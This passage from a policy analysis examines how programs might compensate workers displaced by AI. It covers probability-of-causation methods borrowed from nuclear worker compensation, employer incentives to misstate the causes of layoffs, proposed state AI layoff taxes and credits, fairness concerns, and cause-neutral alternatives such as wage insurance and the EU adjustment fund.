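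Proportional awards can add up to more than the loss when two causes overlap. Suppose 100 workers each lose $10,000 when their jobs are cut, 20 because of AI alone, 30 because of weak demand alone, and 50 because of both together, where neither cause would have been enough by itself. AI was necessary for 70% of the losses and weak demand for 80%. If a separate program for each cause paid in proportion to these shares, each worker would receive $7,000 from one and $8,000 from the other, or $15,000 in total. One solution, which Greenland and Robins describe, is to divide responsibility for the joint cases. If each program took responsibility for half of the joint cases, the AI program would pay each worker $4,500 and the other $5,500. Greenland and Robins point out that how to divide these cases is a legal choice that statistics cannot settle.

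A British scheme for nuclear workers combines a threshold with graded payments. British Nuclear Fuels and its unions set it up in 1982, after years of lawsuits over cancer deaths. According to the Central Trade Union Committee's *The Compensation Scheme for Radiation Linked Diseases (CSRLD)* (2026), payments start when the probability of causation reaches 20% and generally rise with it. A worker with a probability of one third would receive some payment, whereas a court would award nothing. The 20% minimum also avoids large numbers of tiny awards.

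### Compensation for American nuclear weapons workers

For 25 years, the U.S. government has used probabilities of causation to decide individual claims. Congress created a program in 2000 to compensate people who developed cancer after working on nuclear weapons. Doctors generally cannot tell from a tumor whether radiation caused it, so the program estimates the chance that it did. A successful claimant receives $150,000 and medical care for the cancer, as Szymendera (2022) explains in *The Energy Employees Occupational Illness Compensation Program Act (EEOICPA)*.

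The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) first estimates how much radiation reached the worker. It uses readings from the badges that workers wore and tests of biological samples. Where those are missing, it turns to records of the site or of coworkers, and if necessary it models the exposure from a description of the work. The Labor Department then calculates the probability of causation (PC):

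PC = radiation risk / (radiation risk + baseline risk)

This is the same calculation as the excess share. Replacing the radiation risk with 200 excess layoffs and the baseline with 400 layoffs gives 200 / (200 + 400), or one third. For most cancers, the radiation risk comes from studies of survivors of the 1945 atomic bombings of Japan and is adjusted to American cancer rates.

The law requires a probability of at least 50%, but it applies this threshold in a way that is unusually generous to claimants. Both the dose and the risk from a given dose are uncertain. The risk may also differ between Japanese and American populations, according to the federal rule reprinted by J. J. Keller (2025). The program's software therefore repeats the calculation many times with different plausible values. Officials use the 99th percentile of the results. According to the CDC, the public health agency that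 includes NIOSH, this leaves only a 1 in 100 chance that the true probability is higher.

In *Implications of Claimant-Favorable Approaches Used in Dose and Probability of Causation Calculations*, Merwin, Stewart and colleagues (2008) calculated how much this changes the threshold. Depending on the cancer, claimants could qualify when the best estimate of the probability that radiation caused it was only about 6% to 22%. Uncertainty about the dose also made it easier to qualify. A lung cancer claim required 16 rem (a unit of radiation dose) if the dose was known exactly, but only 7.5 rem if it was highly uncertain.

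By September 2007 the program had approved about 32% of 12,391 decided cases. It approved 70% of cases involving only lung cancer but under 3% of those involving only breast cancer. Risk models suggested that radiation had caused at most 2% of the workers' cancers. If the same was true of claimants, more than nine in ten payments went to people whose cancer had another cause. The actual share of such payments may be lower, because people with high doses are more likely to claim.

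Merwin and colleagues also write, too strongly, that there is "essentially no chance" that a refused claim involves a cancer caused by radiation. Using the 99th percentile protects claimants against an underestimate of the probability that radiation caused their cancer, but a low probability is not zero. If 1,000 refused claimants each have a true probability of 2%, radiation caused about 20 of their cancers.

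The overall approval rate for individually calculated claims has fallen since 2007. Marion-Moss (2026), in *Program Update*, counted 53,209 completed dose estimates by July 30, 2026. The probability of causation was at least 50% in 13,652 cases (26%) and lower in 39,557 (74%). Precision matters most for claims near 50%, and in August 2024, NIOSH's *Probability of Causation (PC) News & Updates* (2024) described work on making the calculation more precise.

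Most people the program pays for cancer never go through this calculation. They belong to the Special Exposure Cohort, a set of groups whose members the government presumes eligible if they have a listed cancer. Congress named the first groups, including certain workers at three uranium enrichment plants. Others can petition to join if NIOSH cannot estimate their doses accurately enough and the radiation may well have endangered their health. Szymendera reported that the cohort accounted for about 70% of paid cancer cases by early 2022.

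Hughes (2026), in *Special Exposure Cohort Overview*, counted 132 groups added to the cohort by April 2026, out of 268 petitions. By August the government had added another group, construction subcontractors who worked at the Savannah River Site from 1991 to 1993 (Nelson, 2026, in a later *Special Exposure Cohort Overview*).

A related program presumes from the start that radiation caused the illness. It pays people with certain cancers who lived downwind of nuclear tests, without estimating their doses. According to the Department of Justice's *Awards to Date 02/26/2026* (2026), it approved 83.7% of the downwind claims it decided under the rules before July 2025. That is over three times the approval rate for individually calculated claims in the weapons workers' program, though the two programs cover different people.

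Generosity and individual assessment have both been expensive. By August 2026 the weapons workers' program had paid $16.5 billion in compensation and about the same in medical bills (Hanauer, 2026, *Department of Labor's Presentation to the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health*). Those totals include the program's second part, which covers illnesses from other toxic substances.

### Why the method is harder to use for AI

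Nothing measures a worker's exposure to AI the way a badge measures exposure to radiation. An agency could count the hours an AI system ran or the tasks it completed, but the same amount of use might eliminate a job at one firm and save one at another. *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) extends the bounds to causes with more than two levels, so a researcher could compare firms that use no AI, firms that use chatbots and firms that use autonomous agents. Someone would still have to determine each worker's level. If an AI compensation program copied the weapons program's rule of presuming eligibility whenever it could not estimate a dose, it might presume nearly everyone eligible.

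The baseline is also unstable, because layoffs can double in a recession, whereas cancer rates change slowly. Suppose AI adds 200 layoffs per 10,000 workers every year. The excess share is 50% in a good year with 200 other layoffs, 33% with 400, and 20% in a recession with 800. Under a 50% threshold, workers would qualify in the good year but not in the recession, when new jobs are hardest to find. Proportional payment would keep the total at $2 million, but each person's award would fall from $5,000 to $2,000.

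Risk estimates from 1945 remain useful because radiation and human biology have hardly changed since, but AI has changed much faster. The Danish data on chatbots end in 2024 and the Copilot data in mid-2025, so neither would give a reliable probability for someone who lost a job to an AI agent in late 2026. Tian and Pearl warn that their method relies on stable conditions, which are less common in economies than in medicine. An agency could update its estimates every few months, but each update would cover fewer layoffs and be less precise.

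Copying the 99% rule would then have the perverse effect of paying more people when the agency had less data. If the 6% and 4% rates came from 10,000 workers at each set of firms, the 99th percentile for the excess share would be about 42%, and nobody would reach the threshold. With 1,000 workers in each group, it would be about 58%, and everyone would qualify. These figures account only for chance differences between individual workers. Layoffs cluster within firms, so the real uncertainty would be greater.

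Layoffs are easier to assess than cancer in one respect, because employers leave records of their decisions. Marlow's staffing plan and task logs raise the processors' probability from the general estimate of one third to 60%. An agency should use evidence like this where it exists and the group estimate only where it does not. Even with these records, all 20 processors would have the same 60% probability.

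## Limiting false claims and strategic labels

A program that pays for job losses due to AI makes the AI label worth money. New Jersey's A5316, for example, would give certified workers 26 extra weeks of unemployment benefits. At an assumed $600 a week, the label would be worth up to $15,600 to each worker. Whether employers want to help workers get it depends mostly on who pays for the benefits.

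### Who gains from the label

If general taxation pays for the benefits, an employer can help its former staff at no cost by blaming AI for their layoffs, and might save money. A company that would have paid $8,000 in severance could instead pay $3,000 and attribute the layoff to AI, which leaves the worker $10,600 better off and the company $5,000 better off. Neither the worker nor the company has a reason to object, so the agency has to find false claims on its own.

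A levy on AI companies changes little for other employers. The AI companies would prefer fewer successful claims, but they know nothing about a layoff at Halden Freight. If the levy has a fixed rate, like the 5% in New Jersey's S1840, no single claim affects what they pay, so they would have more reason to lobby over the definition of AI displacement than to dispute individual cases.

Employers respond to benefits that other people fund. In Brazil, *Strategic Formal Layoffs* (Van Doornik, Schoenherr and Skrastins) found that eligibility for unemployment benefits raised formal layoffs by 11%. Most of the additional layoffs involved workers who moved into informal jobs, and employers recalled workers when their benefits ended. In France, benefits improve once a worker has held a job for a certain time. *Unemployment Benefits and the Timing of Redundancies* (Khoury, 2019) estimated that employers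 delayed 10% of the layoffs that would otherwise have fallen in the eight weeks before that point.

Changing the stated reason for a layoff is easier than changing its date, so false labels could be more common than these figures suggest. But some businesses avoid mentioning AI because they fear a public backlash, according to Bloomberg Government's *Statehouse AI Job-Loss Solutions Range From Punitive to Positive* (2025). Extra benefits for former staff may not persuade these businesses to cite AI.

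Charging employers for AI layoffs reverses any incentive they had to blame AI. HB 1810, the *Mississippi Human Capital Supplemental Tax Act* (2026), would have taxed employers with at least 50 people for each position "eliminated or left unfilled due to AI implementation." The yearly rate was $5,000 per position for the first ten, $7,500 for the next 40 and $10,000 beyond that. Employers would have paid half the rate in the first year, three quarters in the second and the full rate from the third.

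The revenue would have funded training and support services, not weekly benefits. Halden laid off 100 people, 30 of them because of AI. The table combines the tax with the assumed benefits to show what Halden and its workers would gain or lose from different answers.

| Layoffs Halden attributes to AI | Extra benefits for workers | Cost to Halden if others pay | Mississippi tax, third year | Mississippi tax, first three years |
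|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 30 | $468,000 | $0 | $200,000 | $450,000 |
| 100 | $1,560,000 | $0 | $850,000 | $1,912,500 |

With outside funding, exaggerating AI's role would bring Halden's workers another $1.09 million and cost the company nothing. Under the Mississippi tax, denying AI's role would save Halden $450,000 over three years. The bill set no end date, so the tax would have continued for as long as the positions were missing. The tax on a position in the top band would have been $22,500 over the first three years, more than the worker's extra benefits.

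The bill died in committee on February 25, 2026, according to BillTrack50's *Mississippi Human Capital Supplemental Tax Act* (2026), a bill-tracking page.

### Taxes in New York and a credit in New Jersey

The New York State Assembly's *robot tax act* (2025), A3719, would charge a company once for each worker whose position it replaced with technology. The charge would equal the state and local taxes on the worker's wages, including any she paid herself, for her final year at the company. If those taxes came to $4,000, the company would owe far less than it would have owed for a top-band position in Mississippi.

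The bill defines technology to include machinery and ordinary computer applications as well as AI, which would avoid disputes over what counts as AI, but officials would still have to decide whether technology replaced a worker's position. If the bill's phrase "final year" means the calendar year, a company could reduce the charge by about 90% by dismissing people at the end of January instead of the end of December. Legilist's *A 3719* (2025) lists the bill as still in committee, with no action since January 7, 2026.

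A second New York bill, the State Assembly's *New York workforce stabilization act* (2025), would add a 2% surcharge on business income once AI or other automation had displaced enough employees. The threshold is 25 people for a company with 100 to 250 employees and rises in steps to 250 people for a company with more than 1,000. A company with 240 employees and $20 million in business income would owe no surcharge for displacing 24 people but $400,000 for displacing 25. Displacing another 50 would not increase the surcharge.

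Marlow Claims started with 200 employees, so its threshold would be 25. It would stay below that if officials counted only the 12 claims processors and four software staff. Adding the 15 telephone agents whose replacement never worked would bring the total to 31. The bill does not specify the period for counting. Marlow dismissed the agents in January 2026, so it might also stay below the threshold if officials counted each calendar year separately.

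New Jersey's A5316 would give employers $3,000 for each full-time equivalent employee above a baseline, up to $750,000 a year. For existing companies, the baseline is the number of employees on the date the law takes effect. This formula is narrower than MultiState's description of a tax credit for companies that maintain their headcount while deploying AI.

A company that keeps all 500 of its staff would therefore receive nothing. One that grows to 520 because its sales are rising would receive $60,000 if it also used some AI. A company that replaces 20 claims processors with AI and hires 30 salespeople would receive $30,000. The credit is easy to administer because it requires only payroll records and a statement that the company has deployed AI, so nobody has to determine why any job disappeared. However, it could reward many companies for hiring they would have done anyway.

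### Ways around the rules

The simplest way to avoid a threshold is to split a layoff. California's AI notice applies to 50 layoffs within 30 days, so Halden could dismiss 100 people in groups of 49, 49 and two, more than 30 days apart. In New York, it might not need to split them. National Law Review reports that a mass layoff there requires notice if it affects at least 250 people, or at least 25 people who make up 33% of the workforce. If Halden's 400 office staff were its whole workforce, it could dismiss 131 of them without filing notice.

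The federal WARN Act makes it harder to split layoffs into smaller groups. Employers must add together layoffs within 90 days unless each has a separate and distinct cause, as the law firm Poyner Spruill explains. But this exception would cause problems in a program that pays according to cause. Halden could describe its cuts as 45 layoffs due to falling sales, 30 due to AI and 25 due to a merger, and no group would reach 50. The agency would have to determine the causes of the layoffs before it knew whether the rule applied.

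Some employers stagger layoffs to avoid giving notice, according to Parker Poe's *WARN Act Does Not Prohibit Employers From Spacing Layoffs*, while others do so because they do not yet know how many people they will dismiss. It is less clear how common avoidance is. According to a Cleveland Fed commentary, Addison and Blackburn concluded that the WARN Act had at most a small effect on how many workers received notice. They listed staggering layoffs as one possible reason but found no strong evidence for it over others, such as employers not knowing the law. GAO, by contrast, concluded in 1993 that the act had made notice more likely.

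The evidence that employers respond to size thresholds is clearer. After lawmakers lowered the threshold for mandatory unemployment insurance to four employees, more firms clustered just below it, and firms that had stayed small to avoid the old threshold began to grow. Mississippi's 50-person threshold could have had a similar effect. A company with 55 employees that replaced ten of them would have fallen to 45 and might have owed nothing.

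Companies can also reduce their count of displaced employees by using contractors. If a company moves work to contractors from a staffing firm and later replaces them with AI, it may report none. An agency can ask for invoices from staffing firms and count the hours of everyone who did the work, but this requires records from more companies.

Attrition is harder to judge. Marlow left 12 positions unfilled after people retired or resigned, and the Mississippi bill would have counted them at half the usual rate for the first two years. A lower rate is reasonable if the aim is to prevent layoffs, since nobody lost a job. But a company could make working conditions worse until people resign. Those workers would probably not meet A5316's requirement that the job loss be involuntary, so they would miss out on the extra benefits while their employer paid less tax.

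Companies can also change the date when they begin using AI. HB 1810 would have compared employment with its level in the tax year before the AI system arrived. Suppose Marlow dismissed 20 of its 80 processors at the end of June 2026, covered the work with agency staff, and planned to start using its claims tool in December. With a December start, the baseline would be the 80 processors it had in 2025. If Marlow waited until January 2027, the baseline would be the 2026 average of 70. If officials attributed the whole fall to AI, the one-month delay would reduce the full yearly tax from $125,000 to $50,000. An average over the previous three years would be harder to manipulate, though it would include more job losses that had nothing to do with AI.

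Job titles matter because the Mississippi bill measured employment by job category. If Marlow put its processors in the same category as a sales team that had grown by 15, the loss of 20 processors would appear as a loss of five. The bill also offered $3,000 for each new position that needed different skills from the displaced ones, up to half of the tax due. This would encourage employers to describe ordinary vacancies as new kinds of work. A list of eligible occupations would instead tempt employers to give people a listed title shortly before dismissing them. The agency could limit both problems by using the titles and duties employers recorded a year before the layoff.

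A firm could avoid the tax altogether by outsourcing. If Marlow closed its claims department and paid the AI start-up to do the work, Marlow would not have implemented an AI system, and the start-up would not have displaced any of its own staff. TAA covered workers whose employers switched to buying services from foreign suppliers. An AI program could similarly treat buying a service that AI performs as adopting AI, but the agency would need to know how the supplier does the work.

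### When claims raise an employer's taxes

Employers in nearly every state already have a reason to dispute unemployment claims, because experience rating generally raises their taxes when claims succeed. Washington State charged all employers the same tax rate for 13 years before it introduced experience rating in 1985. *Employer Contestations and Access to Unemployment Insurance* (Hertel-Fernandez and Gould-Werth, 2026) reports that the change may have lowered claims by 10% to 18%, while refusals over the reason for leaving a job rose by 51% to 66%. The estimates come from one state and do not show how many of the additional refusals were correct.

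Hertel-Fernandez and Gould-Werth also surveyed 1,508 Americans who had been unemployed between 2019 and 2024. Of the 526 who had applied for benefits, 26% reported that their employer had contested the claim, and 36% of those workers received benefits anyway. Employers contested 29% of claims from people without a college degree and 20% of those from graduates. The rate was 11 percentage points lower in 2020, when states suspended experience rating for pandemic-related layoffs. This is consistent with employers contesting claims to save tax, but mass layoffs in a pandemic are also harder to dispute.

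A contested claim may be invalid. Lachowska, Sorkin and Woodbury (2022), in *Firms and Unemployment Insurance Take-up*, tried to separate eligible from ineligible workers using Washington records from 2005 to 2013. They could not observe eligibility, so they assumed that when a company shrank, the additional people who left were eligible. They then used changes in claims and disputes at shrinking companies to infer how employers treated eligible workers.

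Their estimates imply roughly the following for every 1,000 people who leave a job:

| | Eligible | Ineligible |
|---|---|---|
| People who leave | 667 | 333 |
| Claim benefits | 400 | 50 |
| Employer contests the claim | 12 | 6 |
| Refused after a contest | 2 | 4 |

Employers were four times as likely to contest an ineligible claim as an eligible one, so their objections were useful evidence of ineligibility. But eligible claims were so much more common that two thirds of contested claims were eligible. The largest error was that about 270 eligible people never filed a claim. Employers did not cause all of these missing claims, though claims tended to fall at companies that began contesting more of them.

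Weakening employers' tax incentive to contest claims would probably reduce disputes. The *Supplemental Appendix for Employers and Unemployment Insurance Take-Up* (2025) estimates that a 10% cut in experience rating would reduce contested claims by about 16%. An earlier version found that such a cut would reduce errors overall, because it would encourage more eligible than ineligible people to claim. That calculation leaves out any extra layoffs employers would make if layoffs cost them less.

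An AI compensation program that charges employers could have many more wrongful refusals than Washington did. At Washington's rates, employers' objections would wrongly deny benefits to about six of every 1,000 people who really lost their jobs to AI. The national survey's rates would give 166, but that is too high for eligible workers because some people in the survey did not qualify. The survey may also have counted informal discouragement as well as formal disputes. Still, it is usually harder to establish whether AI caused a layoff than whether someone resigned, so employers would have more room to object.

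Employers can also avoid future charges by hiring fewer people. *Payroll Tax Incidence* (2023) studied unemployment tax increases using linked records of employers and workers. Employment growth dropped at the employers most exposed to the increases because they hired less, and the effect was strongest for young and low-paid workers. An AI charge could have the same effect on young people, whose hiring has already fallen most in occupations exposed to AI. The Niskanen Center's *Creating a more dynamic unemployment insurance system* argues for ending experience rating on similar grounds, but accepts that it can reduce layoffs.

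### What the remedies cost

The fewer employers an agency audits, the larger the penalty must be to deter false reports. Suppose an employer can save $10,000 in tax by falsely denying that AI displaced someone. If the agency audits 5% of employers and always finds the truth, the penalty has to exceed $190,000, on top of the unpaid tax, for lying to lose money on average. If it audits 25%, a penalty of just over $30,000 is enough. HB 1810 gave the state power to audit and required a chief executive or chief financial officer to certify the figures under penalty of perjury. The certification requirement might deter executives more than a fine on the company would.

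The agency could audit claims without delaying payment. A5316's extra benefits would begin only after a worker had used up her regular benefits, which can last 26 weeks. If she applied soon after the layoff, the agency would have several months to investigate before the first extra payment was due. It could approve training grants provisionally in the meantime. Auditing every claim before approving anything would catch more false claims, but it would delay training and probably lead to more refusals where records were incomplete.

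Penalties have to cover both failing to disclose AI's role in job cuts and wrongly claiming it. A5316 would fine employers $3,000 per affected worker for giving no notice of AI-related cuts, but its notice section sets no fine for wrongly naming AI. A cautious employer would therefore file a notice whenever it was in any doubt. If wrongly naming AI carried a fine of $1,000 per worker, the same employer would do better to name AI only when it thought AI was more than 25% likely to be responsible. Equal fines would raise that threshold to 50%.

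Even equal fines would punish honest mistakes about cause. It would be fairer to penalize false or concealed facts, such as a wrong deployment date or a hidden contract, and let the agency decide what caused the job loss. The employer should also repay any benefits paid because of its false statement. Recovering $15,600 from a worker who relied on the employer would be harsh, and fear of having to repay could stop eligible people from applying.

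Evidence from outside the company would make lies easier to detect. An AI supplier can confirm when a customer's account opened and how heavily staff used it, and unemployment records show when people left. But a supplier may refuse to release confidential data without a legal order, and there may be no supplier if the company built its own system. If the agency required supplier records and they existed for only 80% of the people displaced by AI, it would wrongly refuse 200 of every 1,000. It should therefore use these records to check claims but not require them for payment.

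Pooled funding, in which an employer's payments do not depend on its own layoffs, removes employers' financial reason to contest claims. This should lead to faster decisions and fewer wrongful refusals, but more false claims will succeed. Pooling also removes any deterrent to replacing people with AI, which would matter to a legislature that wanted to reduce layoffs as well as compensate workers.

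The agency could instead decide eligibility without asking the employer about the cause, for example by using an occupation list and unemployment records. Decisions would be quick and employers would have little to dispute. But the agency would make different errors, because an occupation list excludes some people AI displaced and includes many it did not.

A legislature that still wants employers to pay could set a charge that doesn't depend on workers' claims. Alaska adjusts unemployment taxes according to changes in an employer's payroll instead of the benefits its former staff collect, and Hertel-Fernandez and Gould-Werth suggest that other states try this. A company cannot lower such a tax by contesting a claim or denying that it uses AI. But it would pay more for cutting its payroll for any reason, so Halden's charge would reflect all 100 layoffs, including the 45 it made because sales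 had fallen.

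## Judging fairness and comparing programs that ignore cause

An agency could catch every false claim and still leave out many people AI had harmed. Proving why a job disappeared is easiest for permanent staff at a large company that keeps good records and makes its cuts all at once. It is much harder for people who worked for a small company, worked for themselves or were never hired.

### People an attribution rule misses

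Suppose 300 people would have applied for the 12 jobs that Marlow left unfilled, and each job would have left the person who got it $5,000 better off. The total loss is $60,000, or $200 per applicant, and an agency could spend more than that processing each claim. Many people may be in this position, because the employment gap for young workers in exposed occupations came mainly from lower hiring. General help for young jobseekers would reach more of them than a claims process.

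A freelance designer can lose her income to AI without anybody laying her off. A client starts using an image generator, and her orders shrink and eventually stop. No employer files a layoff notice, and she probably has no unemployment insurance. Temporary staff have a similar problem, because the company that stops using them was never their employer.

Attribution rules can also penalize people who act early. Suppose two Marlow processors both expect to lose their jobs to the claims tool. One leaves in March 2025 for a job that pays $150 a week less, while the other waits until Marlow lays her off in July. A rule like New Jersey's, which requires an involuntary job loss, would help only the one who waited, even though her colleague now earns $7,800 a year less. Equitable Growth suggests offering workers who want to change careers help before any layoff.

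The 30 people at Marlow who lost their jobs to an AI start-up depend on evidence that the start-up holds. A claim from a small workplace can fail before anyone looks at the evidence. When an accounting firm with nine staff replaces its bookkeeper with software, it files no layoff notice, and the 100-employee threshold in New Jersey's A5316 appears to exclude the bookkeeper. A bookkeeper who lost the same work to the same software at a large insurer could get 26 extra weeks of benefits.

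### Equal losses, unequal benefits

Paying by cause would treat people differently even if officials always got the cause right. Suppose two clerks in the same town each earned $800 a week, and each needs a year to find another job. The first lost her job because AI took over her work, and the second because the employer lost a contract. If ordinary benefits are $400 a week for 26 weeks, both get $10,400. If AI displacement adds another 26 weeks, the first clerk gets $20,800.

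The Progressive Policy Institute's *Why U.S. Policymakers Should Renew TAA (For Everyone)* (2022) makes this objection to Trade Adjustment Assistance, questioning whether there is a strong ethical case for treating a displaced clothing worker as more entitled to help than a displaced waitress or gas station attendant.

The difference is harder to defend when the extra money goes to someone who was already better off. Suppose AI displaces a programmer who earned $2,000 a week, and she gets $800 a week for 52 weeks, or $41,600. A warehouse packer who earned $600 a week loses his job in a downturn and gets $300 a week for 26 weeks, or $7,800. The programmer gets more than five times as much, and she is more likely to have savings. Equitable Growth calls it perverse to be much more generous to someone who loses a well-paid job to AI than to a low-wage worker laid off for another reason.

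TAA had less of this problem. In the 2021 fiscal year, only 19% of the people it covered were college graduates and half had no education beyond high school, according to the Progressive Policy Institute. An AI program would probably favor better-paid workers. Under the 2023 Eloundou scores, workers in the highest-paid fifth are about seven times as likely as those in the lowest-paid fifth to have a highly exposed occupation. Paying everyone the same weekly amount would narrow the gap between the programmer and the packer, but it would not help the second clerk.

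### When a skill loses its value everywhere

One reply is that workers may lose more from AI layoffs than from other layoffs. If Marlow loses a client to an ordinary competitor, its claims processors can apply to the competitor for the same kind of job. If every insurer buys a claims tool, there may be no such job to apply for, and the processors would have to start in another occupation at lower pay.

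The evidence for this is thin. Job losses from trade seem to have been unusually harmful because they were so concentrated. If Holzer is right that AI's effects will be less concentrated, those losses are a poor guide to AI. Measuring the effect of AI directly would require following displaced workers' earnings for several years, and most layoffs attributed to AI are too recent for that.

Even if workers displaced by AI turn out to lose more on average than other displaced workers, cause would be a crude way to find the people who lost most. A processor displaced by AI who finds an equally paid job within a month has lost little, while a travel agent whose employer went bankrupt may have lost a career. If the size of the loss matters, a program can measure it without determining the cause.

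Wage insurance, which A5316 would also offer, does this. If a processor's pay falls from $1,000 a week to $700, a program that covers half the gap pays her $150 a week, or $7,800 a year. Officials need her old and new payslips, which are much easier to get than her former employer's staffing plan.

TAA began offering a version of this in 2009 to workers over 50, paying up to $10,000 each. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared displaced workers just above the age cutoff with those just below it. The two groups should otherwise be much alike, so a sudden difference at that age is probably due to the insurance. According to Equitable Growth's summary, eligibility raised the probability of having a job by 8% to 17% over the two years after displacement, and the effect then faded to zero. Over four years, it raised total earnings by $18,000. The researchers also found that the insurance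 returned more revenue to the government than it cost, even without counting possible savings on programs such as disability insurance.

The results are unusually good for a program of this kind, but they come from people close to 50 who had lost their jobs to trade. Younger workers might respond differently. A much larger program might help its members partly at the expense of other applicants for the same jobs. Wage insurance also pays nothing to someone who finds no work, or to a graduate with no previous wage to insure.

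### What the winners owe

A second reply is that people who gain from a change owe something to those it harms. Kennedy argued that the government had "an obligation to render assistance to those who suffer" from its trade policy. Supporters of Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) apply a similar argument to companies. The civil rights leader Al Sharpton wrote that companies profiting from AI have an obligation to the workers it displaces. Jon Shirley, a former president of Microsoft, said the companies bringing in AI should pay to fix the harm the technology will cause.

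Kennedy's version is weaker for AI because companies make most of the decisions to adopt it. But the government still has some responsibility for AI's effects because it subsidizes the technology. Data centers can use several federal tax breaks that Senator Ron Wyden wants to end, including research credits and accelerated write-offs for new equipment.

The argument about companies has a different problem. If the start-up had won Marlow's client by answering the telephone faster, hardly anyone would say it owed Marlow's staff compensation, because businesses take customers from each other all the time. Someone who thinks AI is different needs a reason, such as the size of the gains or how few companies receive them.

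Even if AI companies owe a debt to the workers AI displaces, they could pay it into a common fund for everyone who loses a job. The objection is that those workers would then share the money with people to whom the companies owe nothing. This objection is serious when the fund is small, but less so if other taxpayers contribute enough to cover everyone else.

### Whether targeted aid keeps political support

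Someone who rejects both arguments might still favor targeted aid because it reduces opposition to a change that benefits most people. The main evidence is Margalit's study of the 2004 election, which found that trade-related job losses provoked a stronger backlash where the government had denied help to a greater share of workers. He concluded that compensation can be "a political tool for politicians that want to advance trade liberalization."

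His finding about refusals can also count against a strict test of cause. Places with many refusals received less money, but officials had also told more people there that trade was not to blame. The study does not show which of these angered voters. If the lack of money angered them, a cause-neutral program should win at least as much support, because it refuses fewer people. If voters wanted the government to acknowledge what had happened to them, a general benefit might not satisfy them. None of the research that Equitable Growth describes compares the two kinds of program.

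Targeted programs have also had trouble surviving. Equitable Growth contrasts TAA, which was often at risk of termination, with more successful social insurance programs. It also argues that politicians used TAA as an excuse to avoid trade policies that might have prevented some job losses. In 1973 President Nixon proposed phasing out TAA in favor of more generous unemployment benefits for all workers, but Congress expanded it the following year.

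### Europe's fund without a causal test

The European Union set up its Globalisation Adjustment Fund in 2007 for workers displaced by changes in world trade, and extended it in 2009 to those displaced by the financial crisis. Since 2021 the fund has covered displaced workers whatever the reason for the restructuring, according to the European Commission's *Mid-term evaluation of the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund for Displaced Workers* (2025). Cause still matters for public employees, who are excluded if their government dismissed them because of budget cuts.

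National governments, not workers, apply for the money. According to EUR-Lex's official summary of the law, *European Globalisation Adjustment Fund for Displaced Workers (2021-2027)*, a country can apply when more than 200 people lose their work within four months at one company or in one region, or within six months among businesses in the same sector and area. The threshold used to be 500. Self-employed people count, so the fund can help some of the freelancers whom an American layoff rule would miss. Marlow's 75 layoffs would be too few on their own, but the country could include them in an application for the whole region.

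The fund pays at least 60% of the cost of services such as training, job-search help and support for starting a business. Allowances and hiring incentives cannot exceed 35% of the package, and recipients must take part in training or look for work. The fund therefore helps people find new jobs but does little to compensate them for losing their old ones.

Removing the causal test has not made the European fund fast. The Commission found that decisions took 5.5 months on average, down from 7.2 months in the previous period. TAA investigators had to establish the cause, yet they took an average of 61 days to decide a petition, according to congressional testimony quoted by the Progressive Policy Institute. The European fund is slower partly because the Commission has to analyze each application, and then the European Parliament and the member governments have to approve the money.

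Few countries have used the fund. The European Commission's evaluation covers 18 approved applications from seven countries, received between May 2021 and the end of 2024. A European database recorded 514 restructurings with at least 200 job losses in 2023 and 2024. Countries may not have needed help with many of these, and the Commission also attributes the low use to a lack of awareness and experience. Spending has also been low. The Commission says the fund can spend up to almost €1.467 billion from 2021 to 2027, or about €210 million a year. EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2023)482* (2023) shows that countries requested €39 million for 11 cases in 2021 and 2022, less than a tenth of the limit for those two years.

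In the first seven completed cases, about half of the workers found new jobs, compared with 60% in the previous period. The Commission warns that the sample is small. Neither figure accounts for workers who would have found jobs without the fund.

Since May 20, 2026, the fund can also support workers at risk of redundancy who need new skills for a different role or employer, according to *European Globalisation Adjustment Fund for Displaced Workers (EGF)* on the Belgian government site employment.belgium.be. This could help someone like the processor who left Marlow early, but only if the restructuring were large enough.

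### Benefits that rise with unemployment

Wyden's Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act would mainly improve ordinary unemployment insurance, which already pays people regardless of why their employer no longer needed them. The U.S. Senate draft would require states to provide at least 26 weeks of benefits and to replace at least 75% of a worker's pay, based on her best recent quarter, up to a state maximum. That maximum could not be lower than two thirds of the state's average weekly wage. States would have to comply by January 2028.

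Suppose the average wage in a state is $1,200 a week, so the maximum benefit is at least $800. A claims processor who earned $800 a week would get $600. The programmer who earned $2,000 would get $1,500 without the limit, but the state could cap her benefit at $800. The limit therefore removes much of the advantage a well-paid worker would have under a purely proportional benefit.

The bill would also create a jobseeker's allowance for people regular insurance doesn't cover, including gig workers, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). Depending on its rules, the allowance might go to some of the applicants Marlow never hired.

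The 52 weeks of benefits at 8.5% unemployment would not require anyone to identify the cause of the unemployment. An automatic trigger also saves time because Congress does not have to pass emergency programs, as it had to when the pandemic began in March 2020. According to Senator Bennet's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025 Section-by-Section Summary* (2025), those programs did nothing to prepare the system for the next recession.

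A trigger based on the overall unemployment rate could easily miss AI displacement. In a state with a labor force of one million and 4% unemployment, another 45,000 people would have to be out of work at the same time before the rate reached 8.5%. Suppose AI displaced 30,000 people over a year, and each took four months to find a job. About 10,000 of them would be unemployed at any one time, and the rate would rise only to 5%. The share of claimants who use up their benefits without finding work might be a better trigger for this purpose. That share could rise in a few occupations while the unemployment rate stayed low, and officials could calculate it from records they already hold.

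Wyden's bill combines a general benefit for everyone with an extra one that depends on cause. The Senate Finance Committee describes the extra benefit, Transition Wages, as a program for workers displaced by AI disruption. Blake reports that it would give them up to 26 additional weeks of support while they retrain, and also cites a report of income support lasting up to two years. If only people displaced by AI can receive these payments, somebody has to decide whose job loss AI caused.

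### Opening Trade Adjustment Assistance to everyone

The Progressive Policy Institute proposed keeping TAA's benefits but dropping the link to trade, so that any worker displaced for reasons beyond their control could perhaps qualify. In the 2021 fiscal year, TAA served 107,000 workers with $633.6 million, or about $5,900 each. The institute estimated that a general program would cost about $6 billion a year if it served a million workers, which it took as a rough upper limit. It expected savings from no longer having to establish the cause of each layoff to offset some of that, but did not estimate how much.

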